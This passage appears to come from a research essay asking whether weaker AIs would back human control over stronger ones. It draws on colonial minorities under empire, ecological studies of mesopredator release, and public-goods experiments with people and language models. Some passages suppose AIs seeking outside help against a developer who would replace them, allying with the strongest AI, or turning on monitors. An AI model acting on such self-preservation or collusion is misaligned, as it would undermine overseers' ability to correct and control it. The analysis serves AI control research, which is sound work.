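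The settlement was less secure than it looked. According to Mmegi's *Back 4d future*, the rulers learned before they left Britain that they must also let Company troops cross their territories freely, and there was quiet talk of giving Rhodes part of Khama's reserve after all. Other Tswana peoples got no protection. Mmegi reports that while the three rulers were still on tour, the Company took over two smaller territories, Gamalete and the Barolong Farms, with Chamberlain's approval. The Barolong had also sent an envoy to London, but officials would not see him and he sailed home in September.

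Rhodes wanted the border strip as a base for overthrowing the Transvaal's government. At the end of December his associate Leander Starr Jameson invaded with a few hundred men and surrendered within days. After that scandal Britain refused to give the Company the rest of the protectorate. Parsons thinks the rulers' stand in 1895 prepared the way for this refusal. British rule lasted until 1966, when Botswana became independent with Khama's grandson, Seretse Khama, as president. Mmegi's *The establishment of the protectorate (part 16)* points out that Botswana's future under the Company would probably have been tied to that of the Rhodesias, now Zambia and Zimbabwe.

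The Tswana were a weaker party that asked its protector to stay and benefited from this for decades. But Britain always weighed them against its other interests. In the 1950s, partly to avoid offending South Africa, it kept Seretse Khama out of his own country for about six years because he had married a white Englishwoman.

The three rulers succeeded by bypassing local officials, several of whom sided with Rhodes, and appealing to a politician who needed votes. The humans who control AIs could be divided in the same way. An AI whose developer wanted to sacrifice it for a more profitable model might seek help from a government or an outside investigator, but it would lack the public sympathy the rulers found when they toured the chapels.

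### The Nigerian minorities and the Willink Commission

In Nigeria the minorities' fears grew as independence came closer. Britain had divided the country into three regions, each dominated by one people: the Hausa-Fulani in the North, the Yoruba in the West and the Igbo in the East. These three peoples made up about two-thirds of the population. The rest belonged to some 250 smaller groups, according to *Ethnic Minority Conflicts and Governance in Nigeria*, a 1996 study by the political scientist Rotimi Suberu. Voters mostly supported the party of their own people, so a minority could expect to lose every regional election.

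Few of these minorities asked the British to stay. Izuagie notes in *The Willink Minority Commission and Minority Rights in Nigeria* that they had joined the larger peoples in denouncing colonial abuses. Their leaders wanted Britain, before it left, to create new states where their peoples would no longer be outnumbered: a Mid-West state, a Middle Belt state in the North, and a state in the East covering Calabar, Ogoja and Rivers. Failing that, they wanted safeguards in the constitution. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that in March 1957 the Rivers chiefs asked to put their claim to the coming constitutional conference.

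In September 1957 Britain appointed a commission under Sir Henry Willink, a former health minister, to find out what the minorities feared and how to reassure them. It held hearings across Nigeria for nearly five months and reported in July 1958. Witnesses said that a regional government with a safe majority would have no reason to listen to anyone else. Some accused regional governments of misusing the police. The Ijaw, who live in the creeks and swamps of the Niger Delta, said that officials in the inland capitals did not understand their problems.

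The commission accepted that these fears were genuine, but it refused to recommend any new state. It thought each new state would encourage demands for more, and that dividing the country would not necessarily help the poor. It also had evidence that a new state could be disputed. In a passage quoted by Edofolks, it found that support for a Mid-West state was strong around Benin City but weaker farther away. Its instructions also allowed it to propose new states only as a last resort, and Izuagie argues that the option was never really open.

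The commission recommended a bill of rights modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights, a police force under federal control, and a federal board to plan the development of the Niger Delta. It doubted that a bill of rights could restrain a bad government, but thought it would at least provide "a standard to which appeal may be made". The delta board would have no power to compel anyone. Teniola, in *Niger Delta*, quotes the commission's explanation that the board's only sanction would be the working of politics and "the value of votes". The commission assumed that Nigeria would remain a democracy, but the army took power in January 1966.

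The minorities had some leverage as long as Britain could delay independence. At the 1958 conference, the colonial secretary threatened a delay if the parties could not agree on minority rights. The Action Group, the main Yoruba party, had supported new states but dropped the demand when pressing it seemed likely to delay independence beyond 1960. Izuagie defends this as a reasonable sacrifice to end foreign rule. Decades later, a commission investigating Nigeria's past human rights abuses saw the whole affair as evidence that the majority leaders were reluctant to give up territory, according to an extract in McMaster University's *References to Colonialism Nigeria* (2021).

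After independence, Nigerian minorities got their own regions or states when this suited more powerful groups. In 1963 the two parties that ran the federal government created the Mid-West out of the region held by their rival, the Action Group, but refused to divide their own regions. In 1966 Isaac Boro, the Ijaw leader of a small volunteer force, led a rising in the Niger Delta, and a court sentenced him to death. The next year, as the Igbo-led East prepared to secede as Biafra, the military government split the country into twelve states, partly to win over minorities in the East. It also freed Boro, who joined its army and died fighting in 1968. Suberu found that the new states had eased the minorities' problems without ending them, and that disputes in the oil-producing areas and the Middle Belt had killed thousands.

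In Nigeria, the clearest request for British rule to last longer came from the largest region, the North. In 1953 southern politicians proposed self-government in 1956. The northern leader Ahmadu Bello moved to replace the date with "as soon as practicable", and said that the North "did not intend to commit suicide". Onwudiwe (2001), in *The Domination Anxiety in Nigerian Politics*, attributes the North's reluctance to fear of domination by the Yoruba and the Igbo. The North had more people than the other regions combined but far fewer schools, so southerners would have filled most government jobs. By 1960 the North's party led the federal government and no longer needed the British. An AI that was behind its rivals but catching up might likewise support human control until it was ready to compete.

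### The Karen and the Assyrians

The Karen of Burma had a more dangerous relationship with their rulers, because Britain recruited many of them as soldiers and police and used them to control the Burman majority. The Burmese nationalist Aung San and his Burma Independence Army joined Japan's invasion in 1942. As the British retreated, some of his soldiers killed Karen villagers, whom they regarded as collaborators.

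The Karen also fought for the British during that retreat. SOE in Burma's *Rewarding rebuilding Force 136 recognition of sacrifice and heroism* (2021) describes how hastily trained local volunteers and a company of Karen soldiers delayed the Japanese on the Mawchi road by up to seven days. After the war, a British officer named Mackenzie praised the Karen for their loyalty "under the most discouraging conditions" and proposed giving the Karen Hills four-fifths of a 500,000-rupee relief fund.

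Many Karen leaders hoped for a state of their own or continued British protection. But by 1945 Aung San had changed sides and become too important to ignore. Tinker's *Burma Struggle for Independence* recounts that the Allied commander, Lord Mountbatten, treated him as the man on whom Burma's future depended, although the British had until recently called his soldiers the Burma Traitor Army. In December 1946 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, invited him to London to discuss independence. Rebuilding Burma would have cost more than Britain was willing to pay. According to Lost Footsteps, a history site on Burma, the future of the Karen and other peoples who had supported the Allies was left unresolved.

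The Karen then missed a chance to bargain because they believed Britain would rescue them. In February 1947 Aung San met leaders of the Shan, Kachin and Chin peoples at Panglong and agreed terms for a joint state. The Karen leaders took no part because, according to Lost Footsteps, they still expected a better offer from Britain, which never came. Karen News' *We Shall Decide Our Own Political Destiny* suggests that London may have thought a separate state too risky for a small people divided by religion and ideology, though that is a guess.

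The leaders who went to Panglong had stopped counting on the British and made terms with Britain's probable successor. We could expect weaker AIs to do the same once they thought that humans were losing or giving up control. The agreement at Panglong did not make the hill peoples safe. The constitution of 1947 gave the Shan the right to secede after ten years, but the army seized power in 1962 and abolished that right.

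Burma became independent in January 1948, and a war between the Karen and the government began a year later and has continued, with pauses, for more than seventy years. New Mandala's *Burma in limbo* explains that, under a 1947 defence agreement, a British mission in the country oversaw training and procurement for the new army. Ornaverum's *Ignorance not perfidy*, a family historian's account that plainly sympathises with the Karen, says that Britain, their former protector, also sent military aid to the government during the rising. It says the Karen had to use old weapons that British officers had quietly left them.

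The Assyrians of Iraq suffered a massacre within a year of the country's independence. Many of these Christians had fled to Iraq from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey during the First World War. Britain governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate and recruited Assyrian men into the Levies, a force that guarded British air bases and fought Kurdish and Arab rebels. Because of that service, many Iraqis saw them as agents of a foreign power. In 1931, when Britain wanted to end the mandate, its high commissioner told the League that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of trust.

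Iraq became independent in October 1932. The following August, after fighting between the Iraqi army and a group of armed Assyrians returning from Syria, soldiers killed unarmed Assyrians in the town of Simele and the surrounding district. British estimates of the dead are about 600, and Assyrian estimates are as high as 3,000. Britain still had aircraft based in Iraq but did not intervene. It wanted to keep its bases and its influence in Baghdad, so it discouraged the League from sending an inquiry. It went on employing Assyrians to guard the bases.

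Military service had made the Karen and the Assyrians easy to identify as supporters of the old ruler. An AI that reported a rival's plans would be similarly easy to identify, because anyone who later took over the data centre could read the logs. If humans want informers, they have to protect the informers' identities even if humans later lose control, perhaps by keeping no record that links a report to the AI that made it, though that would make it harder to reward the AI afterwards.

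Humans cannot leave as the British did, but they could gradually give up control by letting the most capable AIs run security and supervise the other models because it is cheaper. This might be worse for a weaker AI than an open defeat of humans, since the people who had promised to protect it would still be there and might see no reason to object.

### How far the empires created the loyalty

One objection is that minorities often wanted an empire to stay because it had made them dependent on it. Empires recruited from small groups, gave them jobs and status, and set them against their neighbours. A minority's support may therefore reflect imperial policy more than any interest the minority had beforehand.

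The Ambonese of the Moluccas, in eastern Indonesia, fit this description well. In the nineteenth century their islands were in steep economic decline, and the Dutch wanted soldiers to conquer and police the rest of the archipelago. Nunusaku's *From Black Dutchmen to White Moluccans* explains that the Dutch preferred Christians because they considered them more trustworthy. Many Ambonese Christians left home to become soldiers, teachers and officials. When Indonesian nationalists declared independence in 1945, the people in these jobs had much to lose.

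But many Ambonese did not want the Dutch to stay. Chauvel, who wrote a history of the islands, found that supporters of the Indonesian Republic dominated Ambon's new representative institutions. Moluccan soldiers fought on both sides, and *Tjakalele at full moon* (Steijlen 2018) notes that members of the same family sometimes faced each other. The Republic of the South Moluccas, proclaimed in April 1950 after the Dutch had left, was largely the work of returned soldiers and officials, together with part of the traditional village elite. Indonesian troops invaded and defeated it. *Moluccan separatism* (Witton 2007) reports that Chauvel calls the revolt and its suppression a tragedy for Ambonese society.

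Thousands of Ambonese soldiers were still in Java. The Dutch could not send them home without exposing them to revenge, so in 1951 they shipped about 12,500 people, mostly soldiers and their families, to the Netherlands (Nunusaku, *The Black Dutchmen*). The government dismissed the soldiers from the army on arrival and housed the families in camps, supposedly for a few months. Most never returned home.

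Britain also helped create the problem it asked Willink to solve. It drew the three Nigerian regions and gave them power, which turned hundreds of peoples into regional minorities. Christian missions ran most of the schools elsewhere, but Britain had restricted them in the Muslim North, which contributed to the education gap that worried Bello. David points out in *British colonial policies and the challenge of national unity in Nigeria* that before British rule, oracles, secret societies and marriages had connected people across towns and clans. These ties did not prevent every conflict, but they suggest that the fears of 1957 were not simply ancient.

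Researchers have used statistics to test the wider claim that colonial rule caused later ethnic conflict. In *Colonial Style and Post-Colonial Ethnic Conflict in Africa* (2001), Blanton, Mason and Athow compared former British colonies, where officials often ruled through local chiefs, with former French ones, where government was more centralised. They found more ethnic conflict in the former British colonies and argued that indirect rule had left ethnic groups better organised to compete. Lange and Dawson, in *Dividing and Ruling the World?* (2009), used data on 160 countries from 1960 to 1999. They rejected the idea that colonialism causes civil violence everywhere, but found a link between British rule and violence between communities. Such comparisons cannot fully rule out the possibility that Britain took over places that were already more divided. They also don't measure whether any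 minority wanted an empire to stay.

The objection is weakest for Khama, who feared the Transvaal before Britain governed him and had watched the Company conquer his neighbours. It is partly right for the Karen and the Assyrians, because serving the British helped put them in danger. But the danger was real by then, whoever had caused it, and it gave them a reason to want protection.

Both points apply to AIs. A developer can train a model to praise human oversight, so its praise is poor evidence that it would want oversight for its own sake. Humans could also deliberately make weaker AIs dependent on them, for example by having them monitor stronger ones. That might give the weaker AIs a lasting interest in human control, but it would also give the stronger AIs a reason to attack the monitors first. If humans then abandoned the monitors, other AIs would have good grounds to refuse the job.

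### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of these cases the empire was the strongest party until it decided to leave, so a minority that supported it was backing the side that could win, much as western Europe did in 1945. The Karen soldiers on the Mawchi road are an exception, since they stood by an army in full retreat. But their people had little to hope for from the invaders and could reasonably expect the British to return. Humans, by contrast, might never regain control of the strongest AI if they lost it.

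These minorities and the neighbours they feared were people with families, land and a right to govern themselves. Whether or not AIs have any such claims, the Simele massacre was a crime and Nigerians were right to want independence. Minorities also lived in communities that could stay loyal to a cause for generations, and some of their members could flee, whereas humans would not let an AI flee.

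Humans would also want to change a misaligned AI's goals, whereas Britain wanted something different from the peoples it protected. It took land from the Tswana rulers for a railway and claimed the right to overrule them, but it left them ruling the same people under largely the same customs. The Karen and Assyrians could serve Britain without giving up their identity. Khama might never have sailed to England to defend British rule if Britain had meant to change his goals.

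## What happens to weaker predators when the top predator is removed

When an empire withdrew, it freed some of its former subjects and left others exposed to stronger neighbours. Removing a top predator can affect weaker predators in a similar way, and ecologists have counted which ones gain and which lose.

A mesopredator is a middle-ranked predator that a larger predator kills or keeps away. The rank depends on which other predators are present, so a coyote is a mesopredator where wolves live and the top predator where they don't. When a top predator disappears, mesopredators may multiply and eat more of the smaller animals below them, which ecologists call mesopredator release.

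### Coyotes, cats and birds in California

A century of building around San Diego has left patches of native scrub in steep canyons surrounded by houses. Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, surveyed 28 of these patches for coyotes, smaller carnivores and the birds that breed in scrub. In patches that coyotes never visited, the smaller carnivores (cats, grey foxes, opossums, skunks and raccoons) were more than twice as abundant as in the others, and fewer species of scrub bird survived.

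Coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats, and 21 percent of coyote droppings contained cat remains. Coyotes also protected birds indirectly, because 46 percent of cat owners let their cats out less when they believed coyotes were nearby. Crooks and Soulé estimated that the cats from about 100 houses around a medium-sized habitat fragment bring home 525 birds a year. Some bird species had ten or fewer individuals left in a fragment of that size.

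Pet cats are especially dangerous to rare birds because their owners feed them. A wild predator that eats most of its prey goes hungry and becomes rarer itself, but a pet cat can hunt a species to local extinction and still be fed. Similarly, an AI that didn't depend on weaker AIs could destroy them without losing anything it needed.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and small or old fragments had fewer bird species anyway. But coyotes still made a difference to the number of bird species after Crooks and Soulé allowed for size and age. In 13 fragments, coyotes came and went during the study, and the smaller carnivores were more active while the coyotes were away. Size and age can't easily explain that, since neither changes much within a year.

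### How common the effect is

Ritchie and Johnson (2009), in *Predator interactions, mesopredator release and biodiversity conservation*, reviewed 61 studies of top predators and mesopredators, on land and at sea. More than 95 percent fitted the theory, although Ritchie and Johnson warned that researchers may be more likely to publish results that fit it. Seven of the studies measured changes in both populations, for 14 pairs of predators. In 12 of the pairs, one predator became more common as the other became rarer, and on average the mesopredator's numbers changed about four times as much as the top predator's. The fourfold figure is only a rough guide because there were so few pairs and the results varied so much.

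Fear partly explains these large effects. Eagle owls seldom kill tawny owls, but tawny owls that nested near them raised fewer young. Where eagle owls were common and hiding places were few, tawny owls stayed away altogether, and other owl species moved into those areas. Humans might likewise restrain many AIs by shutting down only a few. If AIs stopped believing that humans could shut them down, that restraint might disappear suddenly.

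According to research that Ritchie and Johnson describe, predators most often kill smaller predators when the larger animal is between 2 and 5.4 times as heavy as the smaller. If the two are closer in size, an attack is too dangerous, and if they are further apart, the smaller one competes too little to be worth the effort. By that reasoning, a very weak AI might be safer than a moderately weak one that wants the same computers as the strongest. But the strongest AI may be able to delete a very weak one with almost no effort, so the weak one couldn't rely on being ignored.

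Bringing a top predator back doesn't reliably reverse the effect. Van Schaik, van Kuijk and Sterck (2024) examined 47 studies in *Understanding mesopredator responses to changes in apex predator populations in Europe*. Rodriguez Curras, Romanski and Pauli (2025), in *Carrion from large carnivores and food from humans subsidize mesocarnivores year round*, report that only about a quarter of studies supported the theory where large carnivores had returned. The timing of a study can also matter, because smaller predators may first change their behaviour and decline only later if that doesn't protect them, according to Utrecht University's *More wolves does not necessarily equal fewer foxes or badgers*.

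Food can also cancel a top predator's suppression of weaker ones. After conservationists released 19 wolves on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, in 2018 and 2019, fox numbers soon returned to their earlier level. Rodriguez Curras and colleagues analysed whiskers from 16 foxes and found that scavenging from wolf kills made up about 62 percent of their winter diet and food from visitors about 28 percent of their summer diet. A weak AI that could run on computing power the strongest AI didn't need would likewise have less reason to want humans to restrain the strongest one.

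The productivity of the land can affect weaker predators more than the top predator does. In Sweden, red foxes increased fastest where wolves and lynx declined fastest, but the land's productivity had about ten times as much effect on fox population growth. The top predator may also have less effect on animals with good defences. One of the few studies in Ritchie and Johnson's review that found no effect was about skunks, which can spray an attacker.

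### The dispute over dingoes

Australia is a harder test of the theory. Its largest land predator is the dingo, a wild dog that arrived a few thousand years ago. Europeans later brought cats and foxes, and at least 40 native mammal species have become extinct since 1788. Native mammals have generally survived better where dingoes remain. After people poisoned the dingoes around one of the last two mainland populations of the rufous hare-wallaby, a small relative of the kangaroo, foxes moved in and that population died out.

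Dingoes eat native mammals, so if they also protect those mammals, they are a dangerous protector, as humans would be for a misaligned AI. That protection depends on dingoes suppressing foxes and cats, and on foxes and cats being a major cause of native mammal extinctions, but researchers dispute both claims.

Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, tested whether dingoes suppress smaller predators at two fenced livestock areas in Queensland, Morven and Tambo. Earlier experiments on open land had found no increase in smaller predators when dingoes were killed, but new dingoes soon replaced the dead ones. *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes* (2014) argued that the data from one such study did not support its conclusions. The fences largely kept new dingoes out. At Morven, trappers removed at least 906 dingoes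 between 2011 and 2019, and in the last year of the study there were no dingo tracks inside the fence. Foxes, cats and goannas (large lizards) still did not increase. At Tambo, dingoes declined no faster inside the fence than outside, so that site provides much weaker evidence.

Landholders at Morven also laid poisoned bait, which can kill foxes and sometimes cats, so people may have been suppressing the mesopredators in the dingoes' place. Castle and colleagues replied that many studies reporting a release had the same problem. But poison would tend to hide a release rather than create one, so it casts more doubt on their failure to find a release than on the studies that found one. Their stronger argument is that most evidence for release in Australia is correlational and can't show that dingoes were the cause.

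Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, challenged the other part of the argument by showing that many native mammals had disappeared from an area before foxes or cats arrived. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reanalysed the same records and found the reverse for cats. On average, people last recorded a species 41 years after cats reached its area and 4 years after foxes did, though the uncertainty range for foxes includes zero. They also point out that native mammals moved to new sites usually survive if managers keep cats and foxes out, and otherwise die. This makes a strong case that cats and foxes are deadly to small mammals, but it is much less certain that dingoes would hold cats and foxes back.

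Elsewhere, studies still find that top predators suppress smaller ones. *Reestablishment of native top‐predator suppresses invasive competitor in coastal Norway* (2026) reports one case and cites evidence that Tasmanian devils limit feral cats, and that raccoon dogs in Finland are less common where wolves and lynx live. Because the effect appears in only some places, it would be unsafe to assume that it holds for AIs.

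### Which AIs would gain if humans lost control

If humans are the top predator, the strongest AI is the mesopredator and the weaker AIs are the animals below it. Ending human control would free the strongest AI and endanger the others, so misaligned AIs would not all share an interest in revolt.

Weaker AIs, however, are more like a third rank of predators than like prey, because the strongest AI would compete with them for computers and would not need to consume them. *What's in a Name?* (2025) reports that ecologists disagree about whether a mesopredator must have weaker predators below it or can have only prey. The difference matters because adding another rank can change who gains when the top predator is removed.

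In Victoria, Australia, people poison foxes to protect wildlife. *Invasive Predator Management Can Mitigate the Impacts of Fire and Low Rainfall* (2025) reports that feral cats are more common in some of the areas where this is done. If dingoes suppress foxes and foxes suppress cats, losing the dingoes would help foxes but could harm cats, and so help the cats' prey. With three ranks of AI, removing the strongest could likewise help the second and harm the third, but only if each rank mainly threatened the one just below it.

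| | If each AI mainly threatens the next one down | If the strongest AI threatens all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI | Gains | Gains |
| Second AI | Loses | Loses |
| Third AI | Gains | Loses |

The right-hand column seems more likely for AIs. A fox has to find each cat it attacks, whereas an AI that took over a data centre could reach every model running there. But if the weakest AI ran elsewhere and its main rival was the second-ranked AI, it might welcome a revolt that its rival feared.

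The table also leaves out what humans do to AIs. California's coyotes protected the birds well partly because they rarely ate them. Humans would retrain or shut down a weak misaligned AI, so its position is closer to that of Cook's petrel, a seabird that nests on an island in New Zealand. Cats there ate both petrels and rats, and the rats also ate petrels. When people reduced the number of cats, the rats multiplied and the petrel population crashed. According to a study that Ritchie and Johnson cite, petrels bred about 3.5 times as successfully with both cats and rats present as with rats alone.

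The petrels were therefore better off with a predator that ate them, because it killed enough of the rats that also preyed on them. They recovered once people removed the rats as well. A weaker AI would presumably also prefer to be rid of both humans and the strongest AI, but it may not have that choice.

The petrels did nothing to keep the cats there. Animals don't foresee what will happen when a top predator disappears, and they can't choose what replaces it. Ecology can suggest which AIs would lose if human control ended, but not whether those AIs would try to preserve it. Unlike a petrel, an AI might foresee the danger and help humans, or it might make a deal with the strongest AI.

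### Animals that shelter near people

Some animals move towards people to get away from larger predators, which ecologists call the human shield effect. This is closer to the position of a weaker AI that turns to humans for protection, because humans are also a threat to the animals they shield.

In *Fear of large carnivores amplifies human-caused mortality for mesopredators*, Prugh, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) tracked 35 coyotes and 37 bobcats, along with 22 wolves and 60 cougars, in northern Washington State. Wolves had begun to return to the state in 2008, while cougars had never left. The two study areas, each about 5,000 square kilometres, were mostly countryside where people farmed, logged and hunted.

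Wolves and cougars strongly avoided people. Where they were present, the coyotes and bobcats preferred places with about twice as much human influence as they did elsewhere. But people were by far the greater danger:

| | Yearly risk of death from people | Yearly risk of death from large carnivores |
|---|---|---|
| Coyotes | 30% | 10% |
| Bobcats | 25% | 7% |

People killed 25 of the 72 animals, mostly by shooting or trapping them. Large carnivores killed at most eight, including two killed by predators the researchers could not identify. Coyotes avoided wolves more than they avoided cougars or people, yet wolves were not known to have killed any of them. Laura Prugh, who led the study, told The Wildlife Society that "their fear of large carnivores was actually stronger than their fear of humans".

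These figures don't quite prove that the animals chose badly. Wolves may have killed no coyotes partly because the coyotes kept away from them, and the death rates don't show what would have happened if they had stayed near the wolves. Food from farms and rubbish may also have made up for some of the danger. Still, the refuge was a poor one, since people killed about a quarter of the animals there each year.

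Prugh and colleagues suggest that the animals may misjudge how dangerous people are because modern weapons give so little warning. A hunter can shoot a coyote from too far away for it to see, hear or smell him, and a trapper doesn't have to be there when the trap closes. Retraining could surprise an AI in a similar way, since its developer can plan it without telling the AI. Unlike a coyote, an AI may have read about what humans do to misaligned models, but it could still misjudge the risk if it relied on how politely people spoke to it to gauge the danger.

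The human shield can work where people restrict hunting. In some protected areas, animals that stay near people survive better. An amnesty for AIs that report a stronger rival might protect them the way hunting limits protect these animals, if the AIs could trust it.

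## Experiments in which people and language models choose an enforcer

Researchers have offered both people in laboratories and language models the choice of whether to live under rules that somebody enforces.

### People who could join a group that punishes

In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* in which 84 people each made this choice 30 times. Gürerk (2007) describes it more fully in the thesis *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The participants played in sets of 12. In each round, everyone joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, including those who put in nothing. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each person could earn more by keeping their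 tokens and still taking a share of the pot.

Everyone then received 20 more tokens. Members of one group kept them. Members of the other could see what each person had contributed, without names, and could spend tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. If everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, each person earned 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

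Only 37 percent of participants joined the punishing group in the first round, and they earned 38 tokens on average, against 44 in the other group. But at least 15 percent of participants were willing to contribute a lot and to pay to punish people who didn't. From the fifth round on, people who contributed heavily in the punishing group earned more than people who contributed little in the other one. By the last round 93 percent had joined the punishing group, where they contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens. The few people left in the other group contributed nothing.

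The people who joined early contributed 12.7 tokens in the first round, and the other group contributed 7.3. Heavy contributors have the most to lose to free-riders, so this is weak evidence that people seek enforcement when others could exploit them. But the early joiners may just have been more cooperative.

Enforcement became cheaper as it took hold. By the end, contributors who punished others earned only slightly less (under 2 percent) than contributors who left the punishing to others. If restraint on AIs worked the same way, a weak AI would gain little by staying out once the restraint was in place, but it would gain a good deal at the start, when somebody has to bear the burden of the first punishments. When Gürerk told new participants how earlier groups had done, more of them joined the punishing group early, and they reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment.

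In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities between 2019 and 2021. In every city most participants ended up in the punishing group, from 64 percent in Oxford to 97 percent in Zurich. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria set in advance. The exceptions were Oxford and Warsaw, where members of the punishing group did not earn significantly more than the others in the last round. The basic finding is therefore solid, at least for Europeans who take part in experiments.

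However, all participants had the same number of tokens and the same power to punish, so the experiment can't show whether weaker players want enforcement more than stronger ones do. The participants also policed one another, with no separate enforcer, which is closer to Assadi's AIs policing each other than to human oversight.

### A single enforcer

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested what happens when one person can act for everybody. In each of 30 rounds, ten people chose whether to produce goods or rob the producers. Producers could spend part of their time defending their goods, which left less time for production. In three sessions, each producer decided how much to defend. In three others, an eleventh person, called "the agent" in the instructions, set one level of defence for all the producers.

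In the theory behind the experiment, about 77 percent of a group's members rob when there is no agent, and the producers spend about 77 percent of their time on defence. If an agent sets defence just above that level, robbery no longer pays, so everyone produces. Each person then has roughly four times as much, even though producers spend about as much time on defence as before. The laboratory results were close to this. Many producers without an agent defended too little and robbery continued, while groups with an agent soon stopped robbing almost entirely. Some agents tried setting defence lower, with little success.

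The agent earned the same as a producer and could not take anything, so it was closer to a neutral referee than humans controlling AIs would be. The participants also could not choose whether to have an agent, and they were all equally strong, so this experiment doesn't measure what weaker players prefer either.

People did worse when they had to organise their own protection. In the experiment Smith, Skarbek and Wilson report in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, participants could use their goods to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Letting them form groups and pool their goods did not make them more cooperative, and may have increased conflict. A group that can defend its members can also plunder outsiders, and the same would be true of an alliance of weak AIs.

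A judge may be a safer enforcer than one's peers. When people can punish each other, some punish group members who have cooperated. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues, this nearly disappeared when judges decided whom to punish. A weaker AI that cooperated would also want assurance that it wouldn't be punished for it.

### The same choice given to language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Gürerk's experiment on language models, with the same payoffs but only 15 rounds. Seven copies of one model played together each time. The tests took place between January and March 2025, so the models are now old. Four were ordinary chat models, and the rest were OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels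 of effort.

| Model | Chose the punishing group | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
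| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Three of the four chat models chose the punishing group almost every time. Most of the reasoning models chose it less often and contributed less. One of o1-mini's explanations was that nothing in the group without punishment could make anyone cooperate, so the best strategy was to contribute nothing. That is a sound argument for contributing nothing once in that group, but it doesn't explain why o1-mini usually joined it, since seven copies of o1-mini would probably do badly there. Models that stopped cooperating were more likely than cooperative ones to give simplicity as a reason for their choices.

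The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, so they are especially uncertain. At medium effort, o3-mini also complicates a simple split between the two kinds of model, because it joined the punishing group every time. But it contributed about the same amount throughout, so its choice of group seems to have made little difference to its behaviour.

Joining the group also didn't mean that a model would punish often. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all, whereas people in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. This matters here because rewards from a weak AI won't deter a strong one that can take what it wants. The model most inclined to punish, o3-mini at high effort, earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if no copy had contributed or punished anything.

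In a second study, punishment did not make models cooperate. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in groups of four over ten rounds. The models didn't choose a group. Teo compared games with and without the option to punish. When people play this game, that option raises their contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20. With it, the models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

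Part of the reason may be that some of the models punished the wrong players. At three of the middle sizes, the models tended to punish the highest contributors most. The largest model punished low contributors instead, but its group still gained nothing. Teo cautions that this pattern changed a good deal with the wording of the instructions, and that the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The models also adjusted little to what happened in earlier rounds. A threat of punishment restrains only a party that foresees it, as the AI in Thompson's zinc example does.

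The two studies are compatible, because an AI can join a group with enforcement and still respond badly to it. But they are weak evidence about current models, because models differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative.

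### Agents that submitted to a robber

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small simulated world in which language models could rob one another and a ruler emerged. It is an early result, with nine agents that all ran on GPT-3.5, which was already outdated. Each agent started with some land and food and had to eat one unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever chose to give.

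At first the agents often robbed each other. They then submitted one by one to stronger neighbours until all of them served a single ruler, which took 21 days in one typical run. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39 percent of all actions before a single ruler emerged to 4 percent afterwards, while farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this to Hobbes's account of how people escape the state of nature.

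But under the simulation's rules, a weak agent could get protection only by conceding to a robber. An agent facing a robber could either resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber permanently became its superior and could take any amount of its land or food. The agent could never refuse its superior or act against it. In return, the superior was supposed to protect it from other robbers.

An agent that has lost to the same robber five times might concede to it only because there is no neutral police force, which the agent would gladly pay a tax to support. An agent that preferred to serve the strong would also concede, so the experiment gives no evidence that weak AIs prefer a strong AI to a neutral protector. Conceding to the robber is also closer to surrendering to Hobbes's conqueror than to joining his agreement among equals.

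The rules favour a single ruler in another way. A subordinate can never leave its superior, and if that superior concedes to another agent, the whole group passes to the new superior. Groups can therefore merge but never split, so as long as some agents occasionally give in, all of them will probably end up under one ruler, whether or not they want one. The rules also explain some of the peace, since they forbid subordinates to attack their superior.

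The ruler may not have been the strongest agent, because the formula for deciding fights gave an agent one standard deviation stronger than average only about a 60 percent chance of beating one that was one standard deviation weaker. Agents with longer memories submitted sooner, but their instructions told them to give in only after losing to the same robber many times, which required remembering those losses.

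### The missing experiment

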